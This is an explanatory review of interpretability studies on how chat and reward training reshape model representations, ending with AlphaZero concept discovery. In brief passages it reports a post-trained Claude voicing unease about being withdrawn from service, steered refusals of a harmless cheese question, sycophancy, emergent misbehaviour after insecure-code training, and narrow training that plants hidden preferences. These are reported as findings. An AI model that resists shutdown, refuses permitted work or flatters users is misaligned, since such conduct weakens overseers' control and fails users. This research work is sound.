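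The penalty can remove a concept from the model where it is weaker. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 in the base model and 6 in the chat model, so $\Delta$ should be 0.83, below the cutoff for chat-only features. Suppose also that training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of 4 per unit of strength. In the base model, this total is 8 if the concept is included at full strength and 4 if it is left out, so training removes it. In the chat model, the total is lowest at a strength of 4, where it is 20, compared with 36 if the concept is left out. $\Delta$ is now 1, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

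The penalty can also split one concept into two features, an effect called latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent jokes in the same direction and with the same strength. This direction is active in both models on texts 1 to 8, only in the chat model on text 9, and only in the base model on text 10. An accurate description would use one shared feature, one chat-only feature and one base-only feature. But a crosscoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with one feature for the chat model, active on texts 1 to 9, and one for the base model, active on texts 1 to 8 and 10.

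| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Total penalty, at 1 per model per joke | 18 | 18 |
| Total number of active features | 10 | 18 |

The penalty does not favor the accurate description over the other one. If training produces the other one, researchers will find a chat-only feature for jokes, even though the base model recognizes the joke in eight of the nine texts where that feature is active.

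To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the scaling factor $\beta_j$ that makes its chat vector best fit each model's real activations. The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In the joke example, the ratio is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A second crosscoder uses a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, 100 per token on average, and sets the others to zero. This rule limits the number of active features instead of penalizing the length of the vectors, so it favors the accurate description of the jokes.

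| Features in Gemma 2 2B | With the penalty | With BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

BatchTopK found fewer chat-only features, but more of its features were truly specific to the chat model. Under a stricter test, 301 of its features qualified, compared with 13 from the first crosscoder. Many of the 301 had missed the 0.9 cutoff. The penalty produced similar errors in two Llama models, where about half or more of the chat-only features were false.

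These counts suggest that chat training removed very few of the base model's concepts and added a modest number, but they provide little information about smaller changes. More than 11,000 of the BatchTopK features fall between the three categories, and Minder and colleagues left the shared features largely unexamined. BatchTopK also favors shared features. It ranks a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, above one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

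One artifact of the first crosscoder was that 109 chat-only features had a base-only twin that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so the base and chat models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

### What the chat-specific features respond to

Minder and colleagues examined texts that activated the BatchTopK features, guessed what each feature stood for, and tested these guesses on new prompts. They describe 15 features in detail. The table shows how strongly four of them responded to pairs of similar requests.

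| Feature | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model can't access | The current price of gold (52) | What determines the price of gold (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed recipe for apple cake (82) | A one-sentence recipe (0) |
| Requests for a summary | Summarizing a passage (101) | Critiquing the same passage (17) |

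Other features respond to jokes, to false statements by the user, and to requests that leave out necessary information. Several concern specific kinds of refusal. One is active when a user asks how to build a bomb but not when a user expresses dislike of French people, and another does the reverse. When the researchers added the first to the model's activations while it processed a question about making cheese, the model declined, citing safety and the complexity of the process. When they added the second at five times the strength, the model warned against stereotypes. Both responses still went on to discuss cheese.

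People can easily name all of these features, and someone whose job is to answer requests, such as a librarian, would recognize most of them. Chat training seems to have given the model categories for its new role, and nothing in these examples suggests that those categories are alien to humans.

It is less clear that the concepts are new to the model. To predict web text well, the base version probably needed some way of recognizing a joke or a request for a summary. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an older one that has become active in different places. About 40 percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on chat template tokens. The base model had little reason to use those positions, so a feature there could be a concept it already represented elsewhere.

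The features affect what the chat model writes. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the contributions of chosen features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. Near the start of an answer, the 1,588 most chat-specific BatchTopK features closed half of the gap left by the unaltered base activations, while the next 1,588 closed only 6 percent of it.

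### Facts, truth and refusal

A more direct way to compare the two versions is to find something in one model and test whether it works in the other. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for factual knowledge, truthfulness and refusal, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To locate factual knowledge, the researchers gave a model a true statement, such as one saying that Paris is in France, and a false one that differed only in the city. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal state at one token and one layer with the state from the true statement. If the model then became more likely to call the false statement true, that token and layer had carried the relevant fact. They repeated this for every token and layer to map where the replacement had an effect. The maps for Llama's base and chat versions had a correlation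 of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, but the researchers first set the weaker effects to zero, which may have made the maps look more alike.

Du, Li and colleagues moved internal states between a base model and its chat version. States from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones. The experiment doesn't show what is new about the added representations, which could hold the same facts in a different format without any new concept.

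For truthfulness, the researchers computed the difference between a model's average internal state after true statements and after false ones:

$$t=\bar h_{\text{true}}-\bar h_{\text{false}}$$

The resulting direction was very similar in the base and chat versions. A probe built from the base model's direction also worked on the chat model. Its accuracy was 96 percent on statements about which class an animal belongs to, compared with 99 percent for the chat model's own probe, and it was slightly more accurate than that probe on some other topics. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the chat model's verdicts about as effectively as using the chat model's own direction. This is good evidence that the distinction between true and false survives post-training and that the model still uses it, at least for simple factual statements.

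The refusal direction carried over much less well. The researchers computed it similarly, from harmful and harmless requests. They then tested whether removing it from the chat model's activations would stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and whether adding it would make the model refuse harmless ones.

| Direction used on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
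|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From a version with SFT only | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

Post-training may have changed how the model uses its concept of harm more than it changed the concept itself. The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests to begin with, and removing its own direction reduced this only to 17 percent, so the direction may be a poor estimate of whatever controls refusal in the base model. But adding the same direction to the SFT version made that model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. The base model may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without connecting the distinction to a refusal.

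Du, Li and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why post-trained models are more confident. These neurons, found in the last layer, make a model more or less confident without changing which answer it ranks highest. They were largely the same in the base and post-trained versions, so the greater confidence must have another cause.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions allow a closer comparison with people, because psychologists have long collected ratings of emotion words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels the emotion, without using the word. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the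 average for all emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral dialogues.

The vectors for fear and anxiety were close together, as were those for joy and excitement. The direction in which the vectors varied most accounted for 26 percent of their variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The next direction accounted for 15 percent and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense each emotion is. Psychologists often treat pleasantness and arousal as the two main dimensions of human emotion. The correlations cover the 45 emotions for which human ratings were available.

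This match is fairly coarse, since 59 percent of the variation lies outside the two directions compared. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find it surprising and expect a much simpler model of word meanings to show something similar. Models other than Claude show it too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations with pleasantness of 0.83 and 0.76 in two smaller open models. The match on arousal was weaker and more than doubled when a different model wrote the stories, so it depends partly on the test material. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the arrangement of emotions matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B.

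Sofroniew and colleagues compared the activations of Claude and its base model just before each began a reply. Across the emotion vectors, the two models' activations had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised the activations for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant", "spiteful" and "enthusiastic". These changes were similar for both kinds of question (a correlation of 0.90) and were larger in later layers.

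In one test, a user asked how Claude felt about possibly being withdrawn from service. The base model replied that it would accept the decision and had no strong sense of self-preservation. The post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" vector was much more active than the base model's.

Post-training evidently changed when the emotion concepts become active. It is unclear whether it also changed the concepts themselves, because the researchers used the same vectors for both models and assumed that the vectors kept their meaning. They also compared only the post-trained Claude with human ratings. To learn whether post-training made the arrangement of the concepts more or less human-like, they would have to compute separate vectors from the base model and compare them with the same ratings.

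### How an unnamed concept could be missed

The studies of emotion, truthfulness and refusal all began with categories that people had already named, so they couldn't have found an unnamed concept. Crosscoders are better suited to finding one because they identify features before anyone names them, but the concept could still be overlooked afterwards.

A new feature could receive the wrong name. As well as inspecting features themselves, Minder and colleagues had a larger language model describe each feature from 30 texts that activated it. They then tested whether the description could distinguish new texts that activated the feature from similar texts that didn't. Suppose a feature groups faulty programs that fail in the same way, and four out of five of them have memory leaks. The label "memory leaks" would do fairly well on this test but hide what was new about the grouping.

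The study also mislabels one refusal feature. A table describes it as responding to requests for harmful instructions, but in the study's examples it responds to the remark about French people and not to the question about the bomb.

The scores are some evidence against there being many unnamed concepts. Among the BatchTopK features, the most chat-specific ones were about as easy to describe as the others. The hard-to-describe features came mostly from the first crosscoder and tended to be the artifacts. But a few unnamed concepts among thousands of features would barely change the average score, and the 15 features described in detail were chosen because they made sense to people.

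Researchers may also discard a concept because they can't interpret it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Before scoring how exclusive a feature was, they removed any that were hard to interpret or had no clear effect on the model's answers. They also tested the method on artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, so they could count any feature that matched none of them as a false positive. They suggest that low interpretability scores could expose false positives in real models. But the full list of concepts in a real model is unknown, and a concept that people lack could get the same low score as a meaningless feature.

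The crosscoder may never find the concept, especially if it is rare. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained further on narrow material, such as false facts on one subject or lists of numbers that transmit a preference for cats. This training can change a model's behavior greatly but its activations only slightly. Representing such a small change barely improves an ordinary crosscoder's accuracy, so it uses its limited number of active features for common concepts, even with BatchTopK. Kassem and colleagues added a training term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models. The new version found features that controlled the trained behavior in all ten models tested. Finding few chat-only features is therefore weak evidence that training added few concepts.

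The reconstruction error is the part of the activations that the features don't capture. In Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in the activations, leaving 12 percent in the error. Over whole answers, giving the base activations all the chat model's feature contributions closed 59 percent of the gap in output between the two models. Substituting only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. The error, which nobody has labeled, therefore accounts for at least as much of the difference in behavior as the features do. It could include unnamed concepts, or only familiar ones that the crosscoder failed to separate.

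A better search would start with features that strongly affect the chat model's answers but have poor descriptions, which are the ones a filter for interpretability removes. Researchers could then test each one with neologism learning.

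## Does reinforcement learning build new representations or reuse old ones?

Several teams have trained models themselves, on small tasks where they chose the reward, to separate the effect of reward from that of example answers. Reward could connect an existing representation to the model's choices, or it could build a new one. Only a new representation could be an unnamed concept that the base model lacked.

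### A maze without emotional meaning

Most rewards come with associations. A model rewarded for writing insecure code can start to behave badly in general, perhaps because its pretraining text connects insecure code with carelessness and malice. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to remove such associations by building a maze from emoji that carry no obvious emotion: a ruler, a card index and a receipt. At each step, the model moved in one of four directions. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and receipts marked the ordinary path. *functional-wellbeing*, a replication by davidafrica, lists the values as +20 for a ruler, −10 for a card index and −0.1 per step, so the best policy is to reach a ruler quickly.

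After training several models in the maze, including a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, Han and colleagues averaged each model's activations separately for choices that led to each kind of tile. They then computed a direction for reward,

$$v_{\text{reward}} = \bar h_{\text{ruler}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar h_{\text{card}} + \bar h_{\text{receipt}}\right)$$

and a direction for punishment in the same way, with the ruler and the card index swapped.

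The researchers included receipts because, with only rulers and card indexes, the two directions would have been exact opposites by arithmetic. With receipts included, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is −0.5 if the three averages are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, and −1 if they lie on a straight line with the receipts in the middle. The original study found about −0.85, so the average for receipts fell roughly between the other two, though the arrangement was closer to a triangle than to a line.

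The replication suggests that this arrangement develops as a model learns the task. In a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, the cosine was +0.15 early in training and −0.86 later. In a Llama model that never mastered the maze, it ended at +0.09. The smaller Qwen3 model reached only −0.54, which davidafrica counts as a success. But that is barely past −0.5, the value at which reward, punishment and an ordinary step are all equally different from one another.

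To find out what the directions stood for, Han and colleagues looked at which words each one made more likely. The punishment direction favored words for failure and impossibility, and it lined up with the model's representations of negative emotions. They also added the directions to the model's activations while it worked on tasks that had nothing to do with mazes. They measured four things:

- **Sentiment:** with the punishment direction added, the model described itself more negatively.
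- **Confidence:** it became less certain of its answers.
- **Backtracking:** it kept abandoning its own reasoning and starting again, to a degree that the researchers call pathological.
- **Refusal:** it turned down more requests.

The reward direction had the opposite effects. The results held when the researchers swapped the emoji, so they don't depend on anything particular to the ruler emoji. They also held across model sizes and families and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, whether training changed all of a model's parameters or only a small added set.

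### Evidence that the direction was already there

Han and colleagues also computed directions from models that had not been trained on the maze. These barely separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, as expected if a ruler has no particular meaning to such a model. But when the researchers added a trained model's directions to an untrained one, its sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusals changed in the same ways. The trained model's direction also separated the untrained model's correct answers from its wrong ones on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, even among answers given with similar confidence.

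Before maze training, the model therefore already had a direction for something like how well things are going, and its later layers already responded to it. Maze training added a link between that direction and a picture of a ruler. Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis. By functional welfare they mean an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

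The models may already have been chat models before their training in this experiment, so the axis could have come from earlier post-training. But the effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained. Pretraining is a plausible source because predicting stories and forum posts requires tracking whether people are getting what they want.

This is good evidence for reuse, because the researchers made the reward as arbitrary as they could and training still drew on a distinction that people would recognize immediately. It also fits Carlsmith's point that a model already has its concepts when reward training begins.

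The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead of reinforcement learning, so the reuse isn't specific to training with rewards. Learning to prefer some tiles to others may be enough to produce it, whether the model learns from points or from examples.

### What the maze can't rule out

A model can master this maze with concepts it already has. It has to learn that one tile is good and another is bad, and to plan a short route. A distinction that people have never made wouldn't improve its performance, so the absence of one is unsurprising. Such a distinction might help in RLVR on hard problems, such as repairing faulty programs. A fair test of whether reinforcement learning builds new representations would need a task that the model can't do well with any concept it started with.

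The method is also more likely to detect reuse than new representations. Suppose the reward direction is the sum of two parts, one for welfare and one for something new that the model built in the maze. If the direction is added to a model that wasn't trained in the maze, the welfare part would change its answers, because the later layers already respond to welfare. The new part would probably have little effect, because those layers never learned to use it, and the results would look the same as if it didn't exist. Han and colleagues acknowledge that welfare may be only part of what reward acts on.

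Tests on unrelated questions also don't show that a trained model needs the axis to navigate the maze. The model might choose tiles by some other means, with the axis becoming active as a side effect. Researchers could check by removing the axis from a trained model and seeing whether the model still reaches the ruler.

### Welfare or confidence

A similar direction appears without additional training. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used 300 scripted conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only "+1" or "−1" as feedback. For the next paragraph after the assistant discovers the rule, the researchers subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activations before the dash from those after it. Averaging this difference over all the conversations and rules gave a direction for being on the right track.

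The direction also generalized to tasks outside the game. Activation along it was higher on correct code than on code with errors, and it dropped just before the model abandoned a line of reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When Jiang and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction, the model backtracked less and wrote fewer comments in its code. Pushing them the opposite way made the model express self-doubt and write long explanations.

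They interpret the direction as an estimate of whether the current approach will succeed, which shows up as confidence. That overlaps with functional welfare, and the two axes may be the same. Measuring the angle between them in one model would help to determine whether they are. Han and colleagues found that their axis tracks correctness at equal levels of confidence, which suggests that theirs, at least, doesn't reflect confidence alone.

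To test what preference training does to the axis, Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", to other words in a list. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value on the axis in 21 percent of trials, about what chance would give. After training, it did in 36 percent. The change carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word, where it was over twenty times as large as for control words. When told to use their preferred word in variable names, 20 of these models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as if someone had pushed them along the axis.

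As in the maze, training attached an existing direction to something arbitrary, but only loosely. The training was meant to make the model pick the preferred word every time, yet another word had the highest value in nearly two thirds of trials. Raising a word's value in the user's list also didn't make the model choose it more often. The direction seems to reflect how the model rates what it has just done, and the preference itself must depend largely on something else.

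### Moving a representation or using it differently

The maze and the word lists show that training can reuse a direction, but not how much the representation changes in the process. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured that change for two faults of language models, repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (going along with what the user believes).

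Training might make a model less sycophantic by changing the internal states associated with sycophancy, which Wang and colleagues call rewriting. It might instead leave those states unchanged but make the model enter them less often, or reduce their influence on its answer. The researchers call both reweighting.

To test whether training rewrites representations or reweights existing ones, they first found a small set of units whose activity predicted the behavior. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, there were 26 such units for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then found the few directions, or combinations of units, that accounted for most of the variation in activity when the behavior occurred. These directions span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. Amplifying the repetition subspace made all 23 tested models repeat themselves more, so the subspace contributes to the behavior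 rather than just resulting from it.

If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are $r$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspaces before and after training, their overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^{\top} U_b\rVert_F^2$$

The overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If two planes share one direction and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the squared cosines are 1 and 0.25, so the overlap is 0.625.

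Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of the same base model to show either more or less of each behavior. The table gives each copy's overlap with the base model.

| Training | More repetition | Less repetition | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

On average, SFT rotated the subspace by 25 degrees and DPO by 8. Applying DPO after SFT did not return the subspace to its position in the base model. For repetition, the subspace moved further away, to an overlap of about 0.60. The researchers conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behavior's geometry, while reward training mostly reweights it.

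DPO may have preserved the subspace simply because it hardly changed the behavior. In the paper's own results, the SFT copies trained to be more and less sycophantic scored 0.89 and 0.44 on one measure of sycophancy. The DPO copies scored 0.37 and 0.34, so training them in opposite directions made almost no difference. The gap was also much larger for SFT on the second measure (0.65 and 0.33, compared with 0.47 and 0.44 for DPO). A fair comparison would train both kinds of model until their behavior had changed by the same amount.

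SFT also preserved most of what distinguished sycophantic states in the base model, so "rewriting" is a strong word for what it did. Wang and colleagues found that, after SFT, the base model's old subspace still separated cases with the behavior from cases without it 81 to 97 percent as well as the new subspace did.

The overlap scores also have a chance level, because two unrelated subspaces with $r$ directions each in a space of $D$ dimensions have an average overlap of $r/D$. In the base model, nine directions covered 90 percent of the variation in the 26 units for repetition, which gives a chance level of 9/26, or about 0.35. For sycophancy, with eight directions and 92 units, it is 8/92, or about 0.09. Raw scores for the two behaviors are therefore not directly comparable, though the chance level matters less when comparing SFT with DPO on the same behavior.

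Even if the contrast between SFT and DPO is real, it comes from two behaviors in one model, and neither behavior is a concept like "bird" or "debt". DPO is also less likely than RLVR to create an unnamed concept, because it doesn't train the model on answers the model has just generated.

### Concept regions under RLVR

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and giving a bonus for correct formatting. Before and during training, they tracked 18 concepts that occur in such problems, including arithmetic operations and units of measurement. For each concept, they collected the model's activations on many examples and recorded the activations' average direction, their spread around that direction, and their magnitude.

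Most concepts hardly changed at any of the five layers examined, but a few became more concentrated. The clearest case was "minute" in a late layer, where the widest angle between an example and the average direction shrank from about 73 to 66 degrees, while the average direction stayed nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning seems to have reused existing representations here and sharpened some familiar concepts, but the training was very light. Accuracy on new problems rose only from 51.2 to 53.6 percent, so there was little improvement that a new representation could have caused. The spread depends on the single most distant example, so one unusual sentence could account for much of the change in "minute". The researchers chose all 18 concepts in advance, so they could only have found changes in concepts that already had names.

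Tang and colleagues contrast these results with CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, whose concepts shifted throughout the network during pretraining. This compares training a network almost from scratch with adjusting a finished one, and any kind of fine-tuning would probably give the same result. Since they didn't include SFT, their experiments can't confirm that reward preserves representations better than imitation does.

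### Fewer dimensions after RLVR

The studies so far each examined particular directions or concepts. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured a property of the whole representation, its effective dimension. A layer may have 4,096 dimensions, but if nearly all the variation between inputs lies along a few directions, the model is in effect using only those few. Let $p_i$ be the share of the variation that lies along direction $i$. The effective dimension is

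$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, it is 4. If one accounts for 70 percent and the other three for 10 percent each, it is about 2.6.

Li and colleagues computed the effective dimension from the last layer of Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released copies from every stage of post-training. The dimension rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR.

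Li and colleagues link the fall to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They tested the model on competition mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. After RLVR, the model did better than before with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. RLVR had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but left it unable to find some others. This is consistent with the ideal reward solution, which only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give. It also fits reuse better than the creation of powerful new concepts, which should have let the model solve problems it couldn't solve in 256 attempts before RLVR. However, losses on some problems could hide gains on a few others, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

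The fall in effective dimension after RLVR doesn't show that a model's concepts have become cruder or less human, because effective dimension doesn't measure which items are near each other. If a researcher swapped the activations for "penguin" and "hammer", the model would place penguins near saws and other tools, but the directions of variation, the share of variance along each, and the effective dimension would all stay the same.

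Representations can become either more or less similar to human concepts when their effective dimension falls. If a model's representations of animals vary equally by ancestry, habitat and a quirk of how the animals' names split into tokens, their effective dimension is 3. Training that removes either the quirk or habitat lowers it to 2, but removing the quirk makes the representations more similar to human concepts, while removing habitat makes them less similar.

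Real models may also show this independence. In Studdiford and colleagues' tests of object concepts, Tülu 3 8B's similarity to people hardly changed during RLVR, the stage at which Li and colleagues saw the dimension of a closely related model's activations fall. This evidence is only suggestive, because the similarity score comes from the model's answers rather than its activations.

The change in dimension shifts the chance level of CKA, which researchers use to measure similarity to people. A raw CKA score could therefore rise during SFT and DPO and fall during RLVR even if the model's real similarity to people stayed the same.

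A drop in effective dimension also doesn't show that RLVR added nothing. A new concept that accounted for 0.1 percent of the variation would change the effective dimension by less than 1 percent, and a much larger contraction elsewhere would hide it. Directions with little variation can still matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variation in the base model OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97 to 16 percent. Accuracy stayed at 97 percent when they removed those ten and kept the rest.

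## Concepts learned by chess programs

The models in those experiments had all learned from human text before their reward training began, so they had human concepts to reuse. DeepMind's AlphaZero started without any human concepts. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. Its concepts must come from the rules of chess, the design of its network and the results of its own play. If reward training tends to produce concepts that people lack, they should be easier to find in AlphaZero than in a language model.

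### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learns from the finished games to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result. AlphaZero therefore learns partly by imitation, as a language model does in SFT, but it imitates a slightly stronger version of itself.

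In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took many of their concept definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 definitions of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 main layers, using copies of the network saved over a million training steps. They trained the probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

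Probes found many of the concepts in the trained network. They usually did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training made the information easy to read. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. Others came later, such as the concept of having both bishops, which was clearest very late in training according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). In the longer preprint of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

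The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the winner from the human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only after about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by AlphaZero's estimates were close to those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and coauthor of the study, compared earlier and later versions by studying games between them. He described a similar order of learning before he had seen the other results.

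AlphaZero's learning of human chess concepts such as king safety is better evidence for natural abstractions than anything from language models, because AlphaZero can't have copied those concepts from people. But people developed the concepts for the same purpose, to win under the same rules. Most human concepts don't serve a single goal that a machine could be trained on, so the chess result is weak evidence about whether AlphaZero would have learned a concept like friendship.

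Similar concepts did not always lead to similar choices. Two AlphaZero training runs developed the human concepts in much the same way, but when McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on a well-known opening, two strongly preferred one standard reply for Black and two preferred another, though human experts consider the replies about equally good. AlphaZero also began by trying all first moves equally and gradually narrowed its choice, whereas people began with one favorite and came to use more over five centuries.

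### What the probes could not explain

For a few concepts, including threats and material, the probes worked best in the early layers and worse in the later ones. The decline for material appeared only after about 100,000 training steps, as AlphaZero grew stronger. This pattern might suggest that AlphaZero was replacing these concepts with others it had learned.

AlphaZero apparently kept the basic concept of material but valued it differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's score for material, which includes adjustments for the position, became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers, while the simple difference in the number of pieces became easier to read with depth.

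Some of the probes' errors also came from how the concepts were defined. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's overall score. The probe favored White more than Stockfish did in 12 of these positions, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula ignores such captures because its search handles them separately. AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead, as a strong human player would, so in these positions it is more like people than Stockfish's formula is.

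The researchers also broke the activations down into components without using human labels, and most of the components they found in later layers had no clear meaning. As with the crosscoder's reconstruction error, these could be unnamed concepts or mixtures of familiar ones. Other researchers have since used sparse autoencoders on chess networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) lists results from this work, and most are familiar concepts, such as the locations of pieces.

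### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new concepts directly. They defined a concept as a unit of useful knowledge and assumed that AlphaZero represents each one as a direction in its activations. Their method had four main steps:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in training and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, which by the standard formula means that it would score about 61 percent against the other. What it knew and the weaker one didn't was likely to be advanced.
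2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and several worse sequences that it had considered. They then looked for a direction along which the preferred sequence scored higher.
3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples.
4. They removed concepts that seemed to be present in human games.

If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations after move $t$ of the preferred sequence, and $z_{t,j}^-$ for those after the same number of moves in worse sequence $j$, the second step looks for a direction $v$ that satisfies

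$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v\cdot z_{t,j}^- \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, and keeping it small means the concept involves few units. As written, a $v$ of all zeros would be a solution, so in practice the method has to require a gap between the two sides. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

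To check the method, the researchers applied a version of it to concepts that people had already labeled. The resulting directions usually identified those concepts in new positions too. In the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they also shifted AlphaZero's activations along the directions for known strategic themes, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses such directions, but the researchers didn't run this test on the newly discovered ones.

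In the teaching test, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's example positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. Students trained on the remaining concepts improved faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

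However, students taught a concept also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The concept examples may therefore be good chess lessons in general, whether or not they share a single concept. Teaching students one concept and testing them on another would show how much of the gain is specific to the concept taught.

The novelty test compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the main directions for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2 percent of the original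 candidates.

This test of whether a concept is new to people compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, as represented by AlphaZero. It doesn't measure how people represent those positions, so it is weaker than it sounds. AlphaZero might often reach a kind of position that grandmasters avoid but would understand, and the test would wrongly count a concept that depends on such positions as new. The test could also miss a concept that is new to people, because a human game may contain a pattern that neither player noticed.

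### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

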